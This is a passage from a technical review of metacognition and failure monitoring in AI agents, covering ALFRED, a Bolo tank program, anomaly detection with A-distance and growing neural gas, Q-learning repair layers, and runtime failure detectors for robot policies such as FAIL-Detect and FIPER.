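A later program, ALFRED, checked more kinds of expectation. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, by Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, describes what it did when a user failed to answer a question within a time limit. It first repeated the question. If that did not help, it asked whether everything was OK, and if there was still no reply, it stopped expecting one. ALFRED also expected every word a user used to be in its dictionary. When a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it asked what "Metro" meant, learned that it was another name for the Metroliner train, and carried out the command.

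These responses are sensible and required very little knowledge of trains. However, a programmer could write the sequence for an unanswered question in a few lines without any general theory of failure. The case of the wrong train is a better test because the cause is ambiguous. In their paper on ontologies, Schmill and colleagues show how the general module would handle it. The user's "No" leaves ALFRED with two contradictory records of what the user wants. The module first treats its model of the user's intentions as the likely source of the error, so it deletes the older record and asks for a new command. When the user repeats the command, another contradiction appears. Since correcting the model did not help, the module next checks the procedure it used to carry out the command. It reconsiders the assumption that any train in Boston would do, and ALFRED picks another train.

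In this account, the lost tank and the contradictory commands activate the same indication, "unanticipated state change", and both are errors in a model or procedure. Schmill and colleagues take this as evidence that essential parts of dealing with the unexpected are the same in very different domains. The two cases do share these categories, but the categories are so broad that they contribute little to the solution. ALFRED recovers because it recorded that it had chosen one train among several, and the Bolo player recovers because it can revise its plans.

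### A tank that learned to shoot first

Players in Bolo compete for refuelling bases and for small forts called pillboxes, on a map with 13 types of terrain. The best existing programs used hand-coded routines, and human players usually beat them by setting traps that the routines did not cover. The Maryland researchers gave their program a simple plan to capture a pillbox by finding one and driving over it. This worked until the researchers made some of the pillboxes hostile. A hostile pillbox fires at any tank within range, and its armour prevents a tank from driving over it. The program lost its tank in the first encounter with one.

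According to Haidarian and colleagues, the module then compared the successful attempts with the failed one and found that the pillbox in the failed attempt had intact armour. It looked for an action that reduces armour, but none of the program's actions was described as having that effect. It therefore ranked all the actions by how likely they seemed to reduce armour and tried them in turn. Firing at the pillbox worked, and the program added this step to its plan.

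This is the developers' best example of recovery from something the program had no instructions for. The program discovered what one of its actions could do, which goes further than choosing from a list of repairs. It still needed armour to be among the properties it could observe and firing to be among its actions, and it relied on the researchers' methods for comparing past attempts, ranking actions and amending plans. The game also replaced every lost tank, so the program could keep experimenting after failures in a way that a rover on Mars could not. Haidarian and colleagues report the result as a pilot study, without win rates or the number of tanks the program needed.

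### What "plug-and-play" leaves to the designer

The table from the vehicle and satellite example can be filled in for these two programs.

| | ALFRED | Bolo player |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Hand-written, such as a time limit for answers | Hand-written, such as the survival of the tank |
| Possible causes | Hand-written | Hand-written, but the program found the role of armour |
| Available repairs | Hand-written, such as repeating a question | Hand-written planning methods; the program found the new step |
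| Selection rule | Rules specific to the program | Rules specific to the program |

The designer must supply more than the phrase "plug-and-play" suggests, even though the general module was meant to provide the possible causes and the selection rule. Besides the initial expectations and the list of corrections, Schmill and colleagues require the designer to state the cost of each correction and to declare relevant properties of the host. If the designer declares that a host uses reinforcement learning, for example, the network will include resetting what the host has learned among the possible corrections. The host must also be able to carry out the module's recommendations, so a recommendation to make a new plan is useless to a host without a planner.

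The pilot studies do not test the general module directly. According to the paper on ontologies, the loop in those programs contained detailed knowledge of the host and was not sharply separated from it. The paths through the ontologies for the tank and the trains are later illustrations of how a general module would reason about those cases.

Perlis and Cox say in their final project report, *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (2012), that the loop improved performance in a reinforcement learner, a dialogue agent, the tank game, robot navigation and a commonsense reasoning program. They also say that the team attached a prototype of the general module to search-and-rescue robots, real and simulated Mars-style rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system. This supports the claim that one module can connect to many hosts, but the report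 gives no measurements of how well the module chose repairs in each.

Preparing the module for dialogue systems took extensive work. To help it recognise when a user was dissatisfied, the team reviewed research on conversation and ran experiments in which people talked to chatbots. The team used the results to build a complete set of indications, failures and responses. Later dialogue programs could reuse this work, but a new domain might need a similar effort. In another system, someone had to decide which settings a simulated search-and-rescue robot would change when collisions increased. The robot changed its safe distance from obstacles, its speed and the time it spent planning a path.

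Schmill and colleagues concede that a simple host gains little from a general module. The reinforcement learner they studied had so few possible failures and responses that a programmer could easily have built all the metacognition into it. They therefore began building a more complex test system with a simulated Mars rover, an interface for commands in English, and a security program that restricted what users and rovers could do. When they described the system, the rover and its controller were working. The rover had seven actions and a total of eight sensors and state variables, and the researchers could block its route or make a sensor malfunction.

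One of the earlier hosts was itself a learned controller. Anderson and colleagues describe an agent that navigated with a neural network. A monitor recorded its collisions and their circumstances. The agent could then retrain the network on particular inputs or start again with different weights, and it learned to navigate faster than before. Both repairs change the network's parameters, so neither is possible with a frozen policy.

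### Learning what is normal

The developers later tried to replace hand-written expectations with ones learned from data. In *Noting Anomalies in Streams of Symbolic Predicates Using A-Distance*, Cox, Oates and colleagues (2012) used one very general expectation, that the data should keep the statistical distribution they had when everything was working.

They tested this on a problem in which trucks and planes deliver packages between cities. A planner describes each state with statements such as "Truck B is at Airport B". The researchers ignored the names and counted only how many statements of each type were true. The counts below follow a plan that delivers one package by air.

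| State | Trucks at a location | Planes at a location | Packages at a location | Packages in trucks | Packages in planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck unloaded | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plane loaded | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Plane has landed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Plane unloaded | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each column becomes a stream of numbers as the agent carries out one plan after another. The program compares a window of early, normal data with a window of the most recent data. For every interval A in a chosen set, it estimates the probability P(A) that a normal value falls in the interval and the probability P′(A) that a recent value does. Up to a constant factor, the *A-distance* is the largest difference |P(A) − P′(A)| over these intervals. For example, suppose the number of packages in planes is zero in 40 per cent of normal states and in 75 per cent of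 recent ones. The interval that contains only zero then gives a difference of 0.35. The program reports an anomaly if the A-distance exceeds a threshold, ε.

The same measure also works on the output of a learned model. Cox and colleagues describe a classifier trained to label DVD reviews as positive or negative, with a score indicating how certain each label was. After 500 DVD reviews, the researchers switched to 1,500 electronics reviews. The classifier became less accurate and its scores fell, and the A-distance could detect the change in the scores without anyone checking the labels. Cox and colleagues suggest monitoring the activations inside a neural network in the same way. This requires access to the network and a sample of normal data, but no definition of a correct activation.

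The method needs a good value for ε, and the best value depends on anomalies that have not happened yet. Paisner, Perlis and Cox, in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, therefore added an algorithm that derives the limit from normal data. At each time step it combines the A-distances of all the counts into one point. A point near the origin means that recent data resemble normal data, and a distant point means that they differ. The algorithm represents the points with a changing set of nodes:

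1. It finds the node nearest to the new point.
2. If even this node is too far away, it creates a new node at the point. Otherwise it moves the nearest node slightly towards the point.
3. It deletes nodes that have had no points near them for a long time.

The original growing neural gas algorithm adds nodes where its errors are largest and lets neighbouring nodes pull on each other. Paisner and colleagues changed this because a short anomaly produces few points, and nearby normal nodes would soon pull the anomaly's node back towards them. They first run the algorithm on normal data and record the distance from the origin to the furthest node that has had at least three updates. During operation, a time step counts as anomalous if its point belongs to a node beyond that distance.

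To create anomalies, the researchers removed one action from the planner, either unloading planes or unloading trucks. Each data set contained 500 normal plans and one or two sections of 100 plans, some or all of which lacked an action. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found. On every data set, the algorithm scored slightly lower than the best value of ε, but finding that value required knowing which plans were anomalous, whereas the algorithm used only normal data.

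It also separated the two kinds of anomaly. Except at the beginning and end of each anomalous section, the truck problem activated one group of nodes and the plane problem another. An agent could use this separation to reconsider how it uses planes without changing how it uses trucks. The active nodes were further from the origin when more of the recent data was anomalous, so their distance gives a rough measure of severity.

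This does not diagnose the cause. A node can indicate that the number of packages in planes is unusual, but not that unloading has become impossible. The counts can also miss important changes because they ignore names. In the table, the state is the same before and after the flight, so it would also be the same if the plane landed in the wrong city. The designer still supplies the normal data, the window length, the distance at which a new node appears and the time after which an old one disappears. Paisner and colleagues left the choice of a repair to future work. As an example, they suggested switching between a planner that prefers trucks and one that prefers planes.

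### From a separate module to an architecture

This work was already part of a larger system, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA). MIDCA kept the note, assess and guide steps. It reasoned about anomalies using the Bayesian network of ontologies, and it could also explain an anomaly by comparing it with past cases.

MIDCA's main change was to apply the three phases at both the object level and the meta-level. At the object level, an agent in charge of deliveries may notice that shipments are late, trace this to a dock strike and look for another route. The anomaly is in the world, and the agent's reasoning may be fine. At the meta-level, an agent whose car runs out of fuel may trace the problem to its own failure to remember to fill up, and learn to check the gauge before it leaves. MIDCA also lets an agent respond to an anomaly by giving itself a new goal, such as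 finding another shipping company, instead of only repairing how it pursues an old one. The drawback is that the loop is part of how the agent perceives, plans and acts, so a designer has to build the agent around it and can't just attach it to a finished host.

Recent research has mostly focused on detecting errors. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) reviews systems in which a learned signal indicates that another model's output may be wrong. Some train a separate model to predict errors. Others compare the output with that of alternative models, check it against rules, or use a language model to criticise it. In one system, a neural network fills in a Sudoku puzzle, a second network marks the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. The second network learns from data which entries to flag, but a person chose the response in advance, and it is always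 the same.

Shakarian finds very little work on deciding how much effort to spend on a problem or whether to continue with it. The Maryland module was supposed to make these decisions when it chose between trying again, asking for help and giving up. Better error detection does not replace them. Shakarian cites a theoretical result that, in some classification problems, corrections based on even a very accurate detector may not improve overall accuracy.

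A poor detector can also be useful if its false alarms do little harm. Shakarian describes a system that translates mathematical problems into equations and passes suspected errors to a more powerful language model. Only 48.8 per cent of its alarms are correct, but the whole system is 87.7 per cent accurate. A false alarm leads only to one unnecessary call to the stronger model. The same detector would be a bad choice for a robot that responds to every alarm by dropping what it is carrying.

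## The loop attached to a reinforcement learner

Most accounts of the metacognitive loop describe single episodes, such as one lost tank or one wrong train. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues also measured the loop's effect. They attached several versions of it to a simple learned controller, changed the controller's environment abruptly, and compared its later performance with that of the same controller without the loop. The controller never stopped learning and could recover slowly without help, so the loop was useful only if it made recovery faster.

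### Q-learning and the test

The controller used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a number for every action in every state. This number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent can collect if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can. After each action, the agent updates the table:

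Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest Q-value among the actions b in the new state s′. The discount factor γ, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, set to 0.5, moves the old estimate halfway towards the new evidence. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. With probability ε, set to 0.05, it acts at random, which lets it discover better options.

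The agent moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After it collected a reward, it restarted on a random square. It had 10,000 turns to learn, and then the rewards changed without warning. For example, the corners might swap values of 10 and −10, or of 19 and 21. Anderson and colleagues tested 22 such changes and ran each one 20 times.

They scored the agent by dividing its average reward per turn by what an ideal policy would earn. If only one corner is worth visiting and it holds 10 points, an ideal policy earns 10/7 (about 1.43) points per turn, because the average distance to a corner is seven steps. An agent that sometimes acts at random cannot reach a score of 1.

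They also estimated the size of each change:

size = T/16 + 3V₊ + V₋

T is the number of squares where the agent should now head for the other corner. V₊ is 1 if a negative reward has become positive, and V₋ is 1 if a positive reward has become negative. Swapping rewards of 10 and −10 makes T 64 and both V₊ and V₋ 1, so the size of the change is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping 19 and 21 has size 0, since the old routes are still good. Standard Q-learning performed worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between size and performance.

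### Three strikes, then a response

The simplest repair layer compared each reward with the one the agent expected. After three violated expectations in a row, it discarded the whole policy, and the agent started learning again from scratch.

A more sensitive version also recorded the usual time between rewards and the usual reward per turn. It counted an anomaly if a reward took three times as long as expected or if the average reward per turn fell to 85 per cent of its expected value. It reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor ones, and some agents went through three or four policies in a single run.

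Two other versions used the same detector but kept the policy and explored more. One raised ε to 0.8 for 2,000 turns. The other raised it to 0.8 and then lowered it steadily to 0.05 over 2,000 turns.

The last version assessed how serious the change was before it chose a response. It gave each anomaly points according to a decision tree:

| Anomaly | Points |
|---|---|
| Reward takes three times as long as usual | 2 |
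| Average reward falls below 80 per cent of its expected value | 2 |
| Negative reward has become positive | 4 |
| Positive reward has become negative | 4 if the agent expected an above-average reward, otherwise 2 |
| Above-average reward has fallen by more than a quarter | 3 |
| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |

After three anomalies, the loop added up the points. If the total was more than seven, it discarded the policy. Otherwise it raised ε by a tenth of the total and let it decay over 2,000 turns. It then waited 2,000 turns before responding again, so that the repair had time to work.

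The scores below are averages over all 22 changes. Anderson and colleagues gave late scores for only four of the versions.

| Version | All turns after the change | Last 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple: discard the policy | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive: discard the policy | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
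| Graded choice | 0.567 | – |

The best version improved on standard Q-learning by 0.037, or about 7 per cent, and the simple version by about 3 per cent. These averages have no error bars, so the difference of 0.001 between the simple and sensitive versions means little. Anderson and colleagues designed the graded version after seeing where the others had failed, and scored it on the same 22 changes, so it might do less well on changes they had not seen.

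The average gain was small, but results varied widely between cases. The simple version's advantage over standard Q-learning grew with the size of the change (correlation 0.79) and was very large when 10 and −10 swapped places. When 19 and 21 swapped places, the simple version did worse than having no repair layer, because it discarded a policy that was still good and had to relearn it. The graded version avoided this mistake and, according to Anderson and colleagues, did at least as well as standard Q-learning after every change.

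The ranking also depends on how long the agent has to benefit from a repair. Steady exploration had the lowest score of the four over all 10,000 turns but the highest late score. By the end it was 200 points behind standard Q-learning in total (0.02 × 10,000). If its late lead of 0.10 per turn had lasted, it would have caught up in another 2,000 turns.

### Corners the agent avoids

The simple version was slow to detect some of the largest changes. Suppose a corner that used to give 10 points now gives −10. Ignoring later rewards, one visit lowers the Q-value of the step that led there from 10 to 0, and the agent stops taking that step. A corner has only two neighbouring squares, so after two bad visits the agent avoids it from both sides. The simple version needs three violations, and the third can take a long time to occur. The sensitive version avoids this delay because it also reacts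 when rewards stop coming.

The extra checks do not help if the agent's usual reward stays the same and a corner it avoids gets better. Suppose one corner still gives 10 points, while the other rises from −10 to 25. Everything the agent expects still happens, so no version of the loop detects the change, and only a random step can reveal it. After each reward, the agent restarts on one of 62 squares, two of which border the avoided corner. From either of these, it has a 0.05 × 1/4 chance of stepping into the corner at random, so the chance per restart is 2/62 × 0.05/4, or about 1 in 2,500. With a reward every seven turns or so, the agent restarts about 1,400 times in 10,000 turns. Leaving aside longer random detours, it has a less than even chance of entering the corner in that time.

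The same blind spot can make the graded version's response too weak for the change. When 19 and 21 swap places, each unexpected reward scores one point, for a total of three. In another tested change, the rewards go from 10 and −10 to 15 and 35. If the agent keeps visiting the first corner, it receives a reward of 15 instead of 10, which again scores one point each time. Both changes lead to the same mild increase in exploration, although the agent should learn a largely new policy after the second. Anderson and colleagues found that, for this reason, the graded version could do worse than the sensitive one after large changes. They suggested making the agent visit particular states after an anomaly, regardless of its policy.

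Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change *dormant* under a policy if it doesn't alter the probability distribution of the agent's observations. No detector can find such a change from any amount of data collected under that policy. Their example is a robot with a weakened motor that its current task doesn't use but a later one will.

Their method therefore sends test signals to the motors, compares each response with those predicted for a healthy and a faulty motor, and updates the probability that each motor has a fault. It also estimates how much strength a faulty motor has left, and scales up the commands to compensate. If a motor is known to have half its strength, the method doubles the commands. If half and full strength are equally likely, it multiplies them by only 1.2, which minimises the expected squared error. The test signals can expose a dormant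 fault, but the designer has to supply the list of parts that may fail, the test movements and the predicted responses to a fault. The method also assumes that at most one part has changed.

Other researchers have the agent try neglected actions on a schedule, which requires less knowledge of the machine. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward of only the one it chose. A good learner soon stops trying the poor options, so it can miss a change in them. The method adds forced trials and a statistical test for changes in their average results, and resets the learner if the test detects one. *DARLING* (2026) applies a similar method to reinforcement learning, with separate tests for changes in rewards and in the effects of actions. With a probing rate of 0.05,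 it would force a trial every 20 episodes. At a higher rate, the agent detects changes sooner but loses more reward, because it spends more time on actions it believes are poor.

### The rules that people set

The 2006 agents learned from experience what to expect, including the size of each reward and the time between rewards. Anderson and colleagues chose nearly everything else: three violations before a response, the limits of 80 and 85 per cent, the points in the decision tree, the threshold of seven, the levels of exploration, the waiting times and the two repairs. The points measure how serious a change is but don't identify its cause, which was enough because only the rewards changed.

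Statistical tests can replace some of these numbers. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) presents an algorithm called MASTER, which runs two tests at every step and restarts from scratch if either fails. The designer does not need to know in advance how often or how much the world will change. But like the simplest version from 2006, MASTER can only respond with a full restart, even when the change is small.

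Anderson and colleagues argue that monitoring matters most for agents that do not learn all the time, because such agents won't recover on their own. Their detectors could monitor an agent with a frozen policy if it still received rewards, but neither of their repairs would work on it.

### Monitors for deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, which can handle camera images or the joints of a walking robot. Some of these networks make predictions as part of their normal operation, and a monitor can use those predictions as its expectations, so nobody has to write them by hand.

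Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, does this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and trains its policy inside that model. If the body or the surroundings change, the model's predictions get worse. A fixed limit on the prediction error would not work, because the error also drifts while the agent is still learning. Yang therefore compares each error with the mean and standard deviation of recent ones, which gives a standardised value z. The detector then keeps a running total:

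S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above its recent mean and stays there, S grows by a net 2.5 with each reading and passes 8 at the fourth. Occasional small deviations do not build up because it subtracts 0.5 from S at each reading.

After an alarm, the agent keeps its networks but deletes most of its stored experience, which describes conditions before the change. Yang tested this on a simulated walking robot by doubling gravity or halving the strength of its motors. Under doubled gravity, an agent that kept training without deleting data averaged 268 points over the first 30,000 frames and 256 over the next 60,000. Deleting old data raised these averages to 323 and 459. A third agent, which kept its data but reset the part of its model that predicts movement, averaged 171 and then 441. Halving motor strength produced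 a similar pattern.

In these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the known time of the change. In separate runs with doubled gravity, the detector raised the alarm itself, 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, and most of the benefit remained. The results come from one walking task and three random seeds that shared their initial training.

When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept all its data returned to about 900 points, while the one that deleted data levelled off at about 716. As in 2006, a drastic repair helped after a severe change and did harm after a mild one. Yang proposes matching the amount of deletion to the size of the change but hasn't yet tested this. The system learns its expectation better than the 2006 agents did but has a cruder rule for choosing a repair. Yang also set the alarm threshold and the amount of data to keep by hand, although the same values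 worked for both severe changes.

Another source of expectations is the *critic*, a network that many agents use during training to estimate how good an action is, while an *actor* network chooses what to do. *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines* describes an agent that uses this division to detect some of its own poor actions immediately, without outside information. Designers then don't have to write a check for each kind of mistake, but the agent still misses some mistakes.

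A monitor can also watch the learning process. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) describes a controller that tracks the error in square brackets in the Q-learning formula, which is the difference between the agent's estimate and its latest experience. If this error begins to vary more than usual, the controller lowers a number called *trust*, and this reduces the learning rate. Trust rises again when the error becomes steadier, but in smaller steps than it fell, so the agent returns to full learning only after a long stable period.

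To test recovery, Zhang and colleagues took 23 saved versions of an agent from one training run and corrupted the learning signal, so that training sometimes favoured worse actions. They then removed the fault and continued training with and without the controller. The final score was higher with the controller in 13 cases and lower in 10. The agent recovered more efficiently with the controller in 12 cases and less efficiently in 11. A controller that made no difference would still come out ahead in 13 or more of 23 cases about a third of the time, so these results are weak evidence that it helps. The controller did best after moderate collapses, where the agent recovered more efficiently with it in six of eight cases.

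The monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe for these experiments is also simpler than the one in their theory. It cuts the learning rate by 15 per cent when reward drops by more than a threshold. It therefore depends on the reward signal, although they say that an advantage of the original measure is that it doesn't. They acknowledge that they set by hand the rates at which trust falls and recovers.

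The most ambitious way to remove hand-set rules is to let the agent learn both what to monitor and how to respond. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) added three learned modules to small agents that looked for food and avoided predators. The modules estimated the agent's confidence, predicted its internal states and adjusted how much it valued later rewards. In the basic test, averaged over 20 random seeds, agents with the modules ate 0.75 pieces of food per death, and agents without them ate 0.74. The confidence estimate hardly varied, and changing it artificially had almost no effect on the agent's behavior.

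Xie then connected the modules directly to the agent's decisions, for example by making it explore more when confidence was low. In a harder environment with changing predators and poisonous food, this raised the ratio from 0.90 to 1.08. Agents with no self-monitoring scored 1.03, and a slightly larger network without the modules scored 1.18. The differences among 1.08, 1.03 and 1.18 were not significant. Xie's first agents could ignore their monitor, and training gave them no reason to use it, whereas the designers of the 2006 agents had fixed what would happen after three violations.

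*Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, by Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield, reports a more positive result on a task in which the agent's control over outcomes kept changing. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* illustrates why this matters with a tennis player who keeps serving faults. More practice helps if the player's technique is poor, but not if a strong wind is causing the faults. In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments, deep agents could solve the task only when the researchers designed them to predict their own action prediction errors, a signal that helps an agent infer how much control it has. The agents then learned to use this signal.

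The results of the two studies may differ because their monitors gave the agent different amounts of new information. Xie argues that the modules mostly repeated information the agent already had in its observations. In the task with changing control, the agent had to infer something it could not observe directly, and its own errors were evidence of it.

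## Detecting that a learned policy is failing

Yang's monitor for the walking robot checked the predictions of the agent's world model, but a robot policy trained by imitation usually makes no predictions and receives no reward. Listing the possible faults in advance does not help much either, because a policy can fail at the same task in many ways. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, recorded one policy trying to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early in some runs and late in others, landed on the peg at various angles, or stayed where it was.

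Recent monitors detect failures without a hand-written rule for each kind, such as a slipping or tilted nut. At each time step, a program computes one number, a *failure score*, from the robot's observations, its planned actions or the activations inside its network. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold derived from recorded runs, or *rollouts*.

Some monitors learn only from successful runs and flag large differences from them as possible failures. They don't need examples of failure, which take time to collect and can involve damaging the robot. Other monitors learn from runs labelled as successes or failures. They can learn which differences matter, but only from the failures their developers have recorded.

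### Nine candidate scores

Xu and colleagues call their method FAIL-Detect. It uses successful runs only, and they compared nine scores for its first stage.

| Score | Input | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | The observation is unlikely, judged after a network has turned it into noise |
| logpO | Observations | The observation is unlikely, judged directly |
| RND | Observations and actions | A trained network fails to copy the output of a random one |
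| CFM | Observations | The path from the observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | Observations | The network has little evidence about such observations |
| DER | Observations and actions | The network has little evidence about which action fits |
| SPARC | Actions | The planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | Actions | Successive plans disagree |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | The observation is far from every cluster in the training data |

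Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and the second learns to copy the first's outputs on data from successful runs. Their outputs are close on similar data but differ on unfamiliar data, because the second network was not trained on anything like it.

Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, relies on *flow matching*, a way of training a network to move points from one distribution to another. Here it moves observations towards random noise:

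1. During training, the program takes an observation O from a successful demonstration, consisting of image features and the robot's state, and a random vector Z of the same length. The network f learns to predict the direction Z − O from points on the straight line between them.
2. During a run, the program takes the current observation O′ and moves it in a single step to Z′ = O′ + f(O′, 0), where 0 marks the observation's end of the line.
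3. The score is the squared length of Z′.

If the network was trained on similar observations, the step ends near the centre of the noise and the score is low. For an unfamiliar observation, the predicted direction is unreliable and the step can end far from the centre. The related score logpO uses the same network to calculate the probability of the observation. This requires an integral that is hard to estimate when an observation has hundreds of numbers, as it does even in the nut task.

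### Where to set the threshold

FAIL-Detect's second stage uses *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from the ranking of past scores without assuming the shape of their distribution. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic rule. The designer records n successful runs that played no part in training and notes the highest score in each. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these n scores, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up.

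With 50 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 49th smallest score, because 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. If a new successful run is just like the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. Using the 48th smallest score would raise this to 3/51, or 5.9 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit.

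Taking the highest score of each run matters because a monitor checks the score many times during a run. A threshold that successful runs exceed at 5 per cent of steps would be far too low. If the steps were independent, a successful run of 100 steps would have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of setting off an alarm. Neighbouring steps have similar scores, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5 per cent.

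A constant threshold has another weakness. Scores change as a task goes on, for instance when the gripper touches an object, so a threshold high enough for the most difficult moment may be too high for the rest. FAIL-Detect therefore lets the threshold vary over time:

1. It splits the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score at each time step and a measure of how much the scores normally vary there.
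2. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest rise above this average, relative to the normal variation. This gives one number per run.
3. It chooses a high quantile of these numbers, as in the basic rule, and uses it to set the distance between the average curve and the threshold.

In both versions, the chance of any alarm during a new successful run is at most α, provided the new run is *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. New lighting, a worn gripper or a different towel can break this condition, and then the bound no longer holds.

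The bound also does not cover failed runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. And it does not give the share of alarms that are genuine, which also depends on how rare failures are.

Even when the condition holds, the bound applies only on average over the calibration sets a designer might collect. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs, the smallest number that works for α = 0.05, so the rule selects the highest of the 19 scores. There is about a 14 per cent chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 scores fall below a level that a tenth of successful runs exceed, and the designer would then get false alarms in at least 10 per cent of successful runs. For some tests on a real robot, Xu and colleagues had only 12 runs for the third step. With that many, the highest value guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/13, or about 8 per cent, although they had set α to 5 per cent.

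### Simulation and real towels

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, such as passing a hammer from one robot arm to another, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a simulated camera by 10 centimetres during a run, crumpled the towel at the start, or replaced it with one of a new colour. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

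Choosing the best score for each task gave an average of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These averages are slightly optimistic, because a designer does not know in advance which score will be best for a task. But logpZO was a fairly safe choice, as it ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. On average, its alarms came before a successful run would have finished, and they often coincided with a visible mishap, such as the gripper losing the nut.

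The thresholds were less reliable than the scores. In simulation, thresholds from normal conditions still worked after the camera had moved. On the real robot, the crumpled or differently coloured towel raised the scores of successful runs too, and some monitors flagged almost every run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped. A hospital that switches to green towels could do this, but recalibration doesn't help the first time something unexpected happens. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

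### Plans that contradict each other

A monitor can also check whether a policy's successive plans agree. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8, its next plan also covers the remaining 8, so there are two versions to compare. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use disagreement between the two versions as a sign of erratic behaviour. For example, a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, but if its plans keep switching between sides, it will probably hit the obstacle.

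The monitor samples many plans at each step and calculates the statistical distance between the old set and the new one. Comparing single plans would cause false alarms, because these policies choose at random among several good plans. The sum of these distances over the run is the STAC score in the table, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs.

The score cannot detect a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. Agia and colleagues detect these failures with a vision-language model, which receives the video so far, the time limit and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an immediate response. In their tests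 on simulated and real robots, the score and the model together detected over 97 per cent of failures, 18 per cent more than either did alone.

A drawback of the running total, however, is that it grows with time, and failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones. When Xu and colleagues tested the score on the nut task, without the vision-language model and with settings from a different task, the average detection time was 352 steps. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so a timer set to 250 steps would have detected failures sooner. With a threshold that varied over time, the average detection time fell to 119 steps.

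### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Scores based on observations measure how unusual a situation is, which is only loosely related to failure. One of the spill-cleaning policies had trained with white and grey towels, yet it succeeded in 76 per cent of 50 runs that began with a green one. A simulated robot assembling a frame failed in 23 per cent of runs under normal conditions. An alarm for anything unfamiliar would needlessly interrupt most of the green-towel runs and could miss a robot that fumbles a familiar part.

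*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method intended to separate the two. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's output is also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the policy's internal encoding of the camera images and the robot's state. It measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of plans and calculating their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups and high when they are scattered.

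Variance would be a poor substitute for entropy. Suppose a policy samples ten plans for passing an obstacle, and five go 9 centimetres to the left and five go 9 centimetres to the right. Their variance is 81. If the ten plans are instead spread evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, including straight at the obstacle, their variance is 33. But entropy is higher for the scattered plans. When the plans are sorted into ten bins, the scattered plans have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and the two groups have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69.

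Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They used 10 to 50 successful runs per task for both training and calibration. On average, both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher in familiar runs that failed than in unfamiliar runs that succeeded, so they tended to separate failure from novelty. The table shows how the results depended on the rule and the threshold.

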